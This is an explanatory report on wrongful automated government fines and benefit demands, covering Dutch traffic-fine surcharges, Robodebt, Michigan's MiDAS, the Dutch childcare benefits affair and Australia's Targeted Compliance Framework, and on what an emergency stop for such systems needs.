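# Stopping automated government decisions that go wrong: why wrongful fines and demands continue after a complaint, and what an emergency stop needs

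## How automated fines and payment demands are issued and collected

Public bodies in many countries use software to fine drivers, bill taxpayers and reclaim benefits they believe they overpaid. Software that makes or prepares such decisions about people is called an automated decision system. Some of these systems apply rules simple enough to write on a page, and others use models trained on examples. The systems produce demands, which are official notices that a person must pay a fine, a tax bill or a benefit debt. If a demand is wrong, later steps in the same process can still add charges to it and pass it to debt collectors unless somebody halts them. An emergency stop is a halt that a person can trigger at once, before anyone has proved the fault, for one case or many.

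An invented case shows how the amount grows. A Dutch driver sells her car to a garage, but because of a fault in the data exchange, the vehicle register still lists her as the car's keeper. A month later a camera photographs the new owner speeding, and she receives a fine of €200. She telephones, explains that she sold the car, and waits for a letter cancelling the fine, but none comes. About eight weeks after the notice she owes €300, and a little over a month later she owes €600.

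### From the camera to the notice

The Netherlands has fined drivers in this way since 1990, when the Wahv, or "Mulder Act", moved minor traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Before then, a driver who ignored a settlement offer from the police or prosecutors had to go before a criminal court, which took up the time of a judge, a prosecutor and a clerk. The Act also changed two defaults that large-scale camera enforcement depends on: a fine now stands unless the driver appeals, and the vehicle's registered keeper gets the fine if the police do not know who was driving.

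De Wilde and Nauta (2025) made the first full evaluation of the law, *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften*, for the justice ministry's research centre. They report 7,860,589 fines for 2024, most of them for speeding offences detected by automatic equipment. The numbers have since grown. According to Auto Review's *Steeds meer automobilisten krijgen deze boete van 440 euro, dankzij één verandering*, the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), which collects the fines, sent out 2.77 million between May and August 2026 and attributes part of the increase to more automatic checks. Fines for holding a phone rose 56% from the same months of 2025, to 123,930. Hart van Nederland's *Fors meer verkeersboetes, mede door extra controles* (2026) attributes that whole rise to about forty movable cameras that detect a phone in the driver's hand.

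De Wilde and Nauta note that an enforcement officer has to impose the fine even when a camera detects the violation automatically. When cameras check drivers for phone use, software picks out the photographs in which a driver seems to be holding a device, and an officer at the CJIB looks at each one before a fine goes out.

The officer can see from the picture whether the driver was holding a phone, but not whether the vehicle register is up to date. That register supplies the name on the notice. It is a source register, meaning an official database from which other systems take their facts. In the invented case, an officer could correctly identify an offence in the photograph and still send the fine to a woman who did not commit it.

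Tax and benefit demands often begin with data matching. Software compares what a person has declared with what an employer, a bank or another agency has on file, and treats a mismatch as a possible debt. The stages from the notice onwards resemble those of a traffic fine, though the deadlines and charges differ.

### Deadlines, surcharges and seizure

A Dutch traffic fine includes a €9 administration charge. Auto Review's *Verkeersboete op de mat* explains that the driver can appeal to the public prosecutor, online or by letter, until the date given on the fine, usually six weeks after posting. If she does nothing by then, the fine becomes final and she has two more weeks to pay.

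The hypothetical driver's telephone call was a complaint, meaning any report that something is wrong, whether or not it has legal effect. It was not an appeal, which is a formal legal challenge to the decision. In the Netherlands, an appeal goes first to the prosecutor and then to a court. Appealing to the prosecutor suspends collection, but her call did not. Drivers appealed only about 6% of fines from 2023.

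If the driver neither pays nor appeals within eight weeks, a first late-payment surcharge adds 50% to the fine. De Wilde and Nauta stress that this surcharge takes effect by operation of law, so no official decides on it and it applies even if the CJIB never sends a reminder. The driver cannot appeal against the surcharge separately. Once the CJIB sends a reminder, she has four weeks to pay the new amount. If she misses that deadline too, the outstanding sum doubles. A fine of €200 therefore becomes €300 and then €600, with the €9 charge unchanged.

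The same offender would owe much less under other Dutch rules. A penalty order, a punishment that prosecutors can impose without a trial, goes up by €20 after the first missed deadline and then by 20% of the outstanding sum, with a minimum of €40. De Wilde and Nauta work through the alternatives for an initial sanction of €200:

| Type of sanction | After the first surcharge | After the second |
|---|---|---|
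| Traffic fine, current percentages | €300 | €600 |
| Traffic fine, original percentages (25% and 50%) | €250 | €375 |
| Penalty order, or fine imposed by a criminal court | €220 | €264 |
| Ordinary administrative fine | €209 or €220 | no second surcharge |

The gap between the two final amounts widens as the original fine increases. A fine of F euros rises to 3F under the traffic law, while a penalty order of €180 or more rises to 1.2F + 24.

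Parliament raised the surcharges from their original percentages to the current ones in the early 2010s. The government argued that only 93.9% of people had paid after the second reminder and that a stronger incentive would improve this. De Wilde and Nauta find no sign in the collection figures that it did. In *(Verkeers)boetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (2026), the CJIB itself says it wants the surcharges lowered.

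In a parliamentary motion of July 2026, Van der Plas (2026) noted that the government had not carried out an earlier request to reduce the surcharges, and asked for a concrete proposal with the 2027 budget. The 50% and 100% surcharges still applied late in 2026, according to Auto Review's *Verkeersboetes op 1 januari tóch omhoog*. The 2.7% increase announced for January 2027 concerns the fines themselves. The Dutch Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether the automatic surcharges are lawful. Its advocate-general advised in July that the state may not impose them on people who cannot pay. Following that advice would help some debtors, but it would not help a driver who can afford to pay but was fined by mistake.

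The CJIB can cancel surcharges in special cases. It also planned to start a trial of free reminders, sent before the first surcharge, on 1 July 2026. The trial would last a year and a half, according to AutoRAI's *Verkeersboete stijgt straks niet meer direct met 50 procent*. A reminder helps someone who forgot to pay. It may at least alert someone who wrongly believes that her telephone call settled the matter.

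If the surcharges do not produce payment, the CJIB first tries to take the money from the person's bank account. It then sends a bailiff with a writ, who can seize goods to recover the debt. After that, the authorities can use coercive measures. They can take away the person's driving licence, then impound a vehicle, and as a last resort detain the person, though no one has been detained since 2022. Every unpaid fine goes through the whole sequence in the agency's computer system, although the CJIB may skip a step that has no chance of working, such as a second attempt on an account it has just found empty.

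By the end of this chain, other organisations are handling parts of the case. Bailiffs have their instructions, the police have an order in their own register to impound a car, and the CJIB can have the debtor blocked from registering a vehicle. Privacy rules also limit what the CJIB, bailiffs and police may tell one another about a debtor's circumstances. Anyone who halts a case this late has to make sure the halt reaches every organisation involved.

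An officer normally checks the photograph at the start of the process, and a bailiff or police officer gets involved near the end. In between, staff look at a case mainly when the driver has appealed or asked for a payment plan. Surcharges are added during this middle stage.

The arrangement is effective at collecting money. People paid 83% of the 2024 fines at the first notice and 93% in total. They paid some 742,000 fines only after at least one surcharge had fallen due, including about 288,000 after the second. The payment rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because it includes people who paid to be rid of the matter, whether or not the fine was right. The authorities themselves had annulled, withdrawn or corrected roughly 307,000 fines, more than half of the 7% that went unpaid.

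### Why one error turns into thousands

A fixed rule is an instruction that people have written in advance. For example, if the measured speed, less a margin, exceeds the limit by a given amount, the system applies a specified offence code and fine. Anyone with access to the rule can work out what it will do.

A learned model is built from examples rather than written rules. To build one that recognises a phone in a hand, developers give a program many photographs labelled with the right answer and adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model gives each new photograph a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a photograph goes forward. Operators typically use a learned model to recognise objects in photographs, whereas a fixed rule is enough to calculate a surcharge.

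Both kinds of software repeat their mistakes because they apply the same instruction, or the same set of internal numbers, to every case until somebody changes it. A clerk who misreads one file may read the next correctly, and other clerks will make different mistakes. If a rule contains the wrong speed limit for a stretch of road, every driver who exceeds that limit there could be wrongly fined. A model that tends to mistake a dark wallet for a phone will keep doing so wherever the camera is moved. A wrong entry in a source register does similar damage even when the software works correctly.

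The Netherlands issued an average of about 21,500 fines a day in 2024. If a fault affected one fine in a thousand, which is rare enough for any single officer to miss, it would produce about 21 wrongful fines a day. There would be around 1,200 after eight weeks, when the first victims would face a surcharge. A month later there would be more than 1,800, and the earliest victims would owe three times the original amount.

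Staff can trace the errors caused by a wrong speed limit more easily than those made by a learned model. A search by road and date will list everyone affected by the wrong limit. A learned model's errors may not share any feature that appears in the records, so staff may have to look at the photographs again.

### What a stop can halt

The smallest halt is a case pause, which stops all further steps against one person while somebody checks the facts. In the Dutch system, the pause has to cover each of the person's fines, because the software follows them separately. De Wilde and Nauta describe how a person with three unpaid fines can, at around the same time, receive a reminder for the first, a visit from the bailiff for the second and notice that the police will impound her car for the third. If the register error in the invented case had led to three fines, collection of the other two would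 continue after a hold on one.

A system stop halts a rule, a data feed, a device or a whole decision system, and affects many people. Switching off one faulty camera or suspending one rule prevents new errors from that source without interrupting other traffic enforcement, but it doesn't help drivers who have already been fined because of the fault. Holding back notices protects people whose cases are still being processed, and can give staff time to locate a suspected fault. Halting collection protects people who have already received a notice by preventing bank seizures, bailiff action and the impounding of cars. Halting the whole system does all of this, but it also stops correct fines and any corrections and refunds that run through the same software.

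These halts are easy to confuse, and under the surcharge rules that confusion can leave drivers owing more. If the CJIB stopped sending reminders while it investigated a fault, the second surcharge would not fall due, because its four-week period starts when the agency sends the reminder. But the first surcharge requires no letter, so it would still fall due, and drivers' debts would rise by half while they heard nothing from the agency.

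A designer has to specify a safe state as well as an off switch. The safe state is the condition a stopped system stays in, chosen to do the least harm during the halt. For traffic fines, it would have to freeze deadlines and surcharges as well as hold back letters. Under present Dutch law, the CJIB could not do this just by switching off its software, because the statute itself imposes the first surcharge.

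## Why a demand continues after the person complains

The driver in the invented case reported the mistake at once, but her debt still tripled. This could happen even if nobody ignored her, because a telephone call does not stop the surcharges.

In system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control, her call would be a feedback signal that never reached the controller. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Avola, a rule-based tool that caseworkers in one Dutch municipality use to assess welfare claims. The paper counts formal routes for objecting among the signals that such a system depends on. In workshops, municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations mapped how the tool fits into the municipality's work. The maps indicated that people might be unable to contest a wrongful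 decision, a hazard that the municipality's public list of algorithms did not reveal. Only eight people took part, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### A complaint outside the appeal procedure

An appeal goes to the CVOM, the prosecution service's central processing office, and must give the number of the fine, the driver's personal details and her reasons. If the driver rang the CJIB instead, her call reached an organisation that doesn't handle appeals, and it met none of the formal requirements. The law makes a prosecutor responsible for deciding appeals, but de Wilde and Nauta report that trained assessors at the CVOM do the work and that no prosecutor ever takes part.

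The body that imposed a fine can also withdraw it without an appeal. The CJIB imposes camera fines, so the driver may have been speaking to an organisation that could have cancelled hers. If a police officer had imposed the fine, a CJIB employee could not have cancelled it, even if they believed her. The CVOM can annul a fine on appeal, but it has no independent power to withdraw one that it knows to be wrong. De Wilde and Nauta recommend that the government look into giving prosecutors this power.

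Drivers of leased cars can have strong grounds for appeal and still lose because they lack a valid authorisation. The leasing company receives the fine, forwards it to the driver and expects him to pay. Only the addressee may appeal, so the driver needs the company's written authorisation for that particular fine. It must be signed in ink by directors with full signing authority, who at leasing companies are often the chief executive and the finance director acting together. They have no time to sign one for every fine, so companies send out standard forms or let customer service write something. The CVOM or the court then rejects the appeal without considering it. One professional representative told de Wilde and Nauta that he turns away public employees with certain leased cars, because a valid authorisation from an employer such as the national roads agency is almost impossible to get.

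### Deadlines that run while the person waits

If the driver spends the six-week appeal period waiting for an answer to her call, she will probably learn that something is wrong when the reminder for €300 arrives. An appeal is late by then, and the CVOM will normally refuse to consider it unless she has a good excuse. The court of appeal in Arnhem-Leeuwarden, which hears all appeals in traffic-fine cases, has been more lenient since 2024, and a person who is slightly to blame for the delay may still get a hearing. It is uncertain whether a telephone call made in time would be enough.

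The CJIB once sent a fine to a prisoner's registered home address because neither the prisoner nor the prison had reported the move. The court excused the late appeal in 2016, and the surcharge that had meanwhile fallen due also turned out to be wrongful. De Wilde and Nauta add that surcharges have occasionally been applied to fines that drivers had appealed in time. That should be impossible, since an appeal suspends collection. They describe such errors as rare but give no count.

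The CJIB, the CVOM or a judge can undo a wrongful surcharge, but the driver can raise it only as part of an appeal against the fine itself. The Arnhem-Leeuwarden court sees no conflict between this restriction and the right to a fair trial, because it considers a complaint about a surcharge to be about how the fine is collected, not whether it was justified. The Supreme Court's advocate-general disagreed in July 2026, arguing that surcharges also deter and punish. Judges may not consider whether the surcharge amounts are reasonable, because Parliament fixed them. The court of appeal confirmed this in 2018 in the case of someone who paid eleven days late, after the first surcharge was already due, and then incurred the second.

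The authorities' own deadlines are looser. The CVOM has sixteen weeks to decide an appeal, counted from the end of the six-week appeal period. Since March 2023, its computer system has produced a letter eight days before that deadline, extending it by ten weeks. Someone who appeals on the day the fine is posted may therefore wait 32 weeks for a decision that still counts as on time. After that she can demand a penalty payment, but she first has to send the CVOM a formal notice and wait two more weeks. The penalty starts at €20 a day. The CVOM has doubled its staff to about 250 and now aims to decide appeals within 49 days, so most people should not have to wait that long.

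A driver who loses at the CVOM can go to court, but she has to deposit the fine plus the €9 charge, up to €234. She has two weeks to pay, with one reminder. Judges often waive the deposit for people who say they cannot afford it, but a person who neither pays nor explains loses the right to a hearing. The CVOM should forward the case file to the court within six weeks, but there is no consequence if it doesn't.

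Cases are often delayed on their way to court, partly because the courts accept only an agreed number a year. In June 2025, about 15,000 cases that were ready for a judge were waiting at the CVOM, the Dutch prosecution service's central processing office. Drivers took 72,215 cases to court in 2023, while the courts closed 40,475. The CVOM and the courts are building a digital system that will pass on each file as soon as it is ready, but this will move the queue to the courts without shortening it.

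Fines do not grow during this backlog, because collection is suspended during the appeal, but the backlog ties up the deposit and leaves people uncertain for months. The debts that do grow belong mainly to people who complained without appealing or appealed too late, and these people are not among the 15,000. The figure also would not include someone whose reply was still in an unopened envelope, as happened to US taxpayers while the tax agency kept sending them automatic notices.

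### A reviewer who consults the same record

If the driver did appeal in time, the CVOM's assessor receives a case summary with the officer's observation, the fined person's personal details, the place of the offence and details of the vehicle. According to de Wilde and Nauta, assessors also check on their own initiative whether the fine was justified, and can ask the enforcement officer for a further statement.

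In this case another statement from the officer would not help much, because the officer can confirm the number plate and the speed but not the name. If the assessor looks up the plate in the vehicle register, the register will still list her as the keeper. Two officials will then have agreed, but both will have relied on the same wrong entry. This would happen even with a careful assessor, so it is a different weakness from the hasty human checks described later.

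The CJIB sends the fine to the keeper's address in the vehicle register. If the letter comes back and the population register has a different address, the CJIB sends it there. If the second letter comes back too, the law treats the keeper as informed. A person whose address is out of date in both registers can therefore owe a surcharge on a fine she has never seen.

When a driver denies receiving a letter, judges normally rely on the posting date in the case summary. The Arnhem-Leeuwarden court considers mistakes in the CJIB's printing and posting process virtually impossible. The driver is therefore disputing a record made by the organisation demanding payment. But the court accepts the appeal if there is no record of posting or if the CJIB used the wrong address. It has also believed people who objected soon after they received a payment statement or an order to hand in their driving licence,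 since that may well have been the first they had heard of the fine.

### Corrections that do not last

Dutch public bodies try to collect each piece of information once and reuse it wherever they need it. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Citizens and businesses not yet at centre of basic registers* (2019), accepted that this is efficient but reported that when the information is wrong, people find it very hard to discover where and when the error arose. They have almost no chance of correcting it and reversing its consequences without help from an authority that understands how the registers fit together.

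Reuse can also undo a correction. For example, a benefits office might charge a claimant with a debt because it has the wrong address for her. A clerk corrects the address in the office's system and cancels the debt, but nobody reports the error to the population register. At the next import, the software compares its copy with the register and restores the old address, because its designers set it to use the register's version when the two differ. If the software then recalculates her entitlement, the debt comes back.

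That example is an inference from how linked systems work. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps partly because the claimant would see a new demand but not the import that caused it. The nearest Dutch evidence comes from criminal justice, where NL Times reports that the Court of Audit found dozens of ways a wrong name can get into the justice system's databases. These include failures in the automatic links between government systems, staff mistakes, legal name changes and misidentification on arrest.

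With traffic fines, the error can return even without an import. If the CVOM annuls the driver's fine but nobody corrects the vehicle register, the next photograph of the car will lead to another fine in her name. She would have to appeal against that one too.

So she needs to correct the register and contest the fine through separate procedures. In 2019 the Court of Audit found no simple, coordinated way for people to see and correct what the government had recorded about them. A national reporting centre, the MFO, now helps people who cannot work out which organisation to approach, according to the Municipality of West Maas en Waal's *Reporting center for errors in government registrations*. In *Adjusting incorrect personal data*, the Municipality of Leudal promises to correct errors in personal data within four weeks and says people can object if it refuses. But a correction request does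 not count as an appeal against a fine, so someone who waits the full four weeks before appealing has used up two-thirds of the appeal period.

### Copies held by other organisations

By the time somebody corrects the original record, other organisations may have copied it and acted on it. A bailiff instructed to collect a debt will continue until someone withdraws the instruction. Even a successful appeal takes time to get through, because the CVOM, the courts and the CJIB have not fully automated their exchange of documents. De Wilde and Nauta report that this causes delays and that documents sometimes go missing.

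The most serious Dutch example is criminal convictions under the wrong name. Dutch News' *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors* (2025) reports that the Court of Audit found at least 867 of them, 141 for serious violent or sexual offences. NL Times gives the total as 876 and reports whistleblowers' claim that the real number is around 50,000, far more than the audit established. The causes included typing errors and identity fraud.

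Discovering that a conviction is recorded under the wrong name does not necessarily get it corrected. According to NL Times, it has been unclear since 2012 what has to happen after a court declares such an error. A person could therefore get such a ruling and still find that no official knew who had to correct the records. The Court of Audit did not find that innocent people were in prison because of these errors, but it could not rule this out.

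The effects can last for years. In the Romet case, which reached the European Court of Human Rights and is reproduced by Lexploria, other people maliciously registered vehicles in a man's name between November 1995 and March 1997. In 2005 he was still in court, trying to have those responsible prosecuted. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal acknowledged that the police could have investigated more effectively, but decided it was too late for a useful investigation. It also favoured a complete remission in a single administrative act, which would have relieved him of the consequences without a separate procedure for each.

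### Having to prove a negative

The registered keeper must show that she should not have to pay. By law, the prosecutor must annul the fine if she does one of three things. She can make a plausible case that someone used the vehicle against her will and that she could not reasonably have prevented it. She can produce a written commercial rental contract for no more than three months that identifies the hirer. Or she can produce an official certificate or declaration that she no longer owned or kept the vehicle at the time.

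The driver in the invented case needs the certificate to have a right to annulment. But the fault that left her name in the register, and so led to the fine, may also have stopped her from receiving one. A receipt from the garage may still persuade an assessor, because the CVOM can also annul a fine it finds unreasonable, for instance after someone has stolen a car or its number plates. She would then depend on the assessor's judgement.

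Errors in population registers can be similarly hard to correct. In *Adjusting incorrect personal data*, the Municipality of Aalten asks for valid identification, a document that contains the error and an official document with the correct information, such as a marriage certificate. This works well for a misspelt name or a missing marriage, but it is harder for someone who has to show that she never lived at an address, because public bodies rarely issue documents that prove this.

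Even a signed statement from the actual driver does not oblige the prosecutor to annul the keeper's fine. De Wilde and Nauta describe the case of a Mr Falk, who was fined because the driver of his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. He said he had lent the car to someone he had since fallen out with, so he had no realistic way of getting the money back. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Dutch approach. It weighed the need to enforce traffic rules against the keeper's opportunities to defend himself, and found it proportionate to presume that the keeper must pay.

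Dutch courts apply the exceptions strictly. They refused to treat a car rented from a private owner through the SnappCar platform as a commercial rental, and found a scooter's trip log too weak to prove that somebody had hired it. One reason is that Parliament confined the rental exception to commercial contracts in 1997, after one keeper had repeatedly produced forged agreements with a non-existent hirer abroad. Another is that staff at the CJIB regard the keeper's liability as essential to efficient enforcement. The rule is easier to defend when the register is right and the keeper knows who had the car, but when the register is wrong, the rule requires the keeper to explain what happened to a vehicle she no longer has.

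### What the appeal figures measure

Drivers lodged 530,375 appeals with the prosecutor in 2023, equal to just over 6% of the 8.46 million fines. The CVOM closed 473,055 appeals that year, annulling the fine in 169,950 of them and changing it in another 8,240. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the authorities cancel or change, was about 38%.

Out of every 1,000 Dutch traffic fines in 2023, about 63 led to an appeal and the CVOM annulled about 20. That is about a third of the appealed fines, but it doesn't show how many of the fines that nobody appealed were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Those who have sold the car or hired it out have more reason to do so than those who remember speeding.

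An annulment also does not always mean that the fine was wrong. At the beginning of 2025 the CVOM wrote to many people awaiting a court hearing to say that it would annul their fines because it had taken too long. De Wilde and Nauta explain that this applied to fines of up to €110 if at least 36 weeks had passed between the first appeal and the file being sent to the court. The CVOM had already ruled on these people's first appeals, and it annulled the fines regardless of whether they had committed the offence. Courts have also reduced fines by a quarter because the CVOM had failed to offer drivers a hearing. These decisions came at the court stage, so they do not explain the prosecutor's figures for 2023, but they would distort any estimate of errors based on court results.

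Some wrongful fines never appear in the overturn rate. In 2023 the CVOM rejected 39,960 appeals without considering their substance, for example because they were late or lacked a valid authorisation. Other people paid a fine they believed was wrong, or telephoned and did nothing more. The rate also went from 35% in 2021 to 42% in 2022 and 36% in 2023, and it seems unlikely that the accuracy of cameras and registers changed that much. To find out how many fines are wrong, someone would have to check a random sample of all fines, including those nobody had contested.

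### Finding where a case is stuck

These questions apply to a Dutch traffic fine, but most would also work for a tax bill or a benefit debt. A case can be stuck in more than one place, so the whole list is worth checking even after one fault is found.

| Question | Record that answers it | What a bad answer means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person appeal, or only complain? | The CVOM's acknowledgement of the appeal, and the CJIB's notes of calls | Without an appeal, collection continues |
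| Was this person entitled to appeal? | The name on the fine, and any signed authorisation | The CVOM may reject the appeal unread |
| When did the appeal period start? | The CJIB's posting record, the address it used and any returned letters | The appeal may be late, or the period may never have begun |
| Has collection really stopped? | The CJIB's payment statement, read against the date of the appeal | A surcharge dated after a timely appeal is probably wrongful |
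| Who has to act next, and by when? | The list of dates in the case file, and any extension letter | The case may be waiting with no deadline that anyone enforces |
| Is the case waiting for a court? | The receipt for the deposit, and the date on which the CVOM forwarded the file | The person may have missed a payment, or the file may be in the backlog |
| What did the source register show on the date of the offence? | The history of the entry at the vehicle authority or municipality | The fine may rest on a wrong name or address |
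| Did the reviewer look beyond that register? | The reasons for the decision, and the documents in the file | The review may have repeated the original error |
| Has anyone corrected the register, and did the correction last? | The letter confirming the change, and the receiving system's import log | The error may produce another demand |
| Which other organisations have acted on the demand? | The instructions to banks, bailiffs and police, with a confirmation of withdrawal from each | One of them may still be collecting |
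| What proof is missing, and who could supply it? | The transfer certificate, rental contract or police report of a theft | The person may be trying to prove something that only an authority can confirm |

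## Why agencies keep a faulty system running

An official who handles one disputed demand may not know that thousands of other people have the same problem. Lawyers, tribunals and auditors can more easily notice a fault in the rule itself, and they often report it. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands received such warnings about their benefit systems but kept using them, in one case for about five years.

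### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used tax records to claim back benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. The comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 of the most suspicious. From July 2016, software took over most of this work and could send an estimated 20,000 notices a week.

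The faulty rule was income averaging. A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied a total for the year. Unless she produced other evidence, such as old payslips, the software divided the total by 26 and treated the result as her earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year and claims benefit for those 13 fortnights. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year, or A$26,000 in total. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and claimants lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100 in that fortnight. She earned nothing while she was claiming, so she was entitled to the full A$600 each fortnight and owes nothing.

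The software averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job. On that income, her benefit would have been 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$150. The software therefore treats A$450 of each A$600 payment as an overpayment and claims back 13 × 450, or A$5,850.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same all year but goes wrong for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim unemployment benefit for part of a year. The student could clear herself with payslips, but some of the alleged debts were older than the records the tax office expects people to keep.

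The first warning came before the scheme existed. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit law, had legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. According to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, DSS told Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the law might have to change first. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a paper that mentioned this possible change. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging. A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later called the proposal misleading.

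Some people who received notices appealed and won. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, told Parliament that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016, according to DSS's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, made several such rulings in 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department also did not appeal against them. An appeal would have made the case public by taking it to the tribunal's second tier, so not appealing kept the rulings out of the news.

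DSS later asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft which concluded that averaging did not comply with the law. DSS never asked for a final version, and the debts continued.

Deanna Amato's Federal Court case forced the government to stop. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions, told it that debts based only on averages were unlawful. The government conceded the case in November and announced that it would stop raising such debts. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that by then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, several of whom took their own lives while the government was pursuing them.

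In 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead, SBS reported. The government still agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, after the claimants' lawyers returned to court with evidence from the commission. The commission found that Morrison had misled Cabinet, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he had relied on his department's advice.

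### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers, and if the two didn't match, it could automatically issue a finding of fraud. Government Technology reports that it worked without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back as far as 2007. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state collected it by taking money from people's wages and seizing their tax refunds.

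Appeals should have alerted Michigan's unemployment agency early. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. This failure harmed those people and also reduced the number of successful appeals that might have made managers suspicious.

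A consultant's report of September 2014 gave managers another reason to look closely. According to the report, tasks from older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload, and the backlog was expected to continue, partly because staff had to work with data converted from a previous system. Because this warning was about workload and data quality, a manager could have read it without suspecting that most of the accusations were false.

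The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, about four months after claimants sued it in federal court. The lawsuit probably hastened the decision, though the timing alone does not prove it. The two sides settled in early 2017, and according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement "codifies practices" that the agency had already adopted.

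The stop protected new claimants, but people already accused of fraud had to wait for a review. The agency first checked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 of those it checked, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the result prompted Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of the rest.

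The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, but the agency still reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed by May 2017. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to the way the agency had averaged quarterly wage figures. This was much the same mistake as in Robodebt, but in Michigan it led to accusations of fraud as well as debts.

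In August 2017 the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A reversal withdrew only the accusation of fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a second lawsuit, over the money it had seized.

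### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the final amount later. Parents have to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share lost the benefit for the entire year. If she had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her share, she had to repay the full €10,000.

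Software had a smaller role here than in Australia or Michigan. A self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined the ones with high scores. In other cases, an anti-fraud team stopped payments to all the clients of a childcare agency it suspected. Officials applied the all-or-nothing rule in both kinds of cases, so switching off the model would not have protected parents from that rule.

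In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo telling her managers that the authority had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. They did not follow her advice, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, a report on 232 families whose benefit the authority had stopped. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and also recommended compensation. The authority refused at the time and kept recovering benefit from other parents under the same rule.

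The rule ended in October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, reversed its earlier rulings and held that the authority could reduce a parent's benefit in proportion to what she had failed to pay. By then, reporters and a few members of Parliament had been pressing the government for more than a year. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) that ministers, officials, Parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000 each.

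### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. They collect demerits and, after five demerits and an official assessment, can enter a "penalty zone". In this zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, they lose the payment altogether and have to wait four weeks and apply again.

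The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. The department that ran Robodebt, now called Services Australia, decides whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if the job seeker had none. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response to that person's failure.

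Nobody changed the software that cancelled people's payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that when an official found no reasonable excuse for a person's failure and recorded it, the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The official never separately decided whether to cancel, and the software left no room for that decision. Between April 2022 and July 2024, this led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but only about 16% of the people using the employment service. By December 2025, the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

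DEWR had a chance to catch the fault a year before the new law took effect. In April 2021 Services Australia received a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must", and said it was "critically important" to meet. Four days later, after a meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes and was not meant to change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

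External lawyers gave DEWR the first clear warning in September 2023, when it had consulted them about something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the problem and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, without a court order and before the lawyers had finalised their advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers it unclear whether DEWR should have acted as soon as it heard of the risk, but thinks the department knew enough to act by March.

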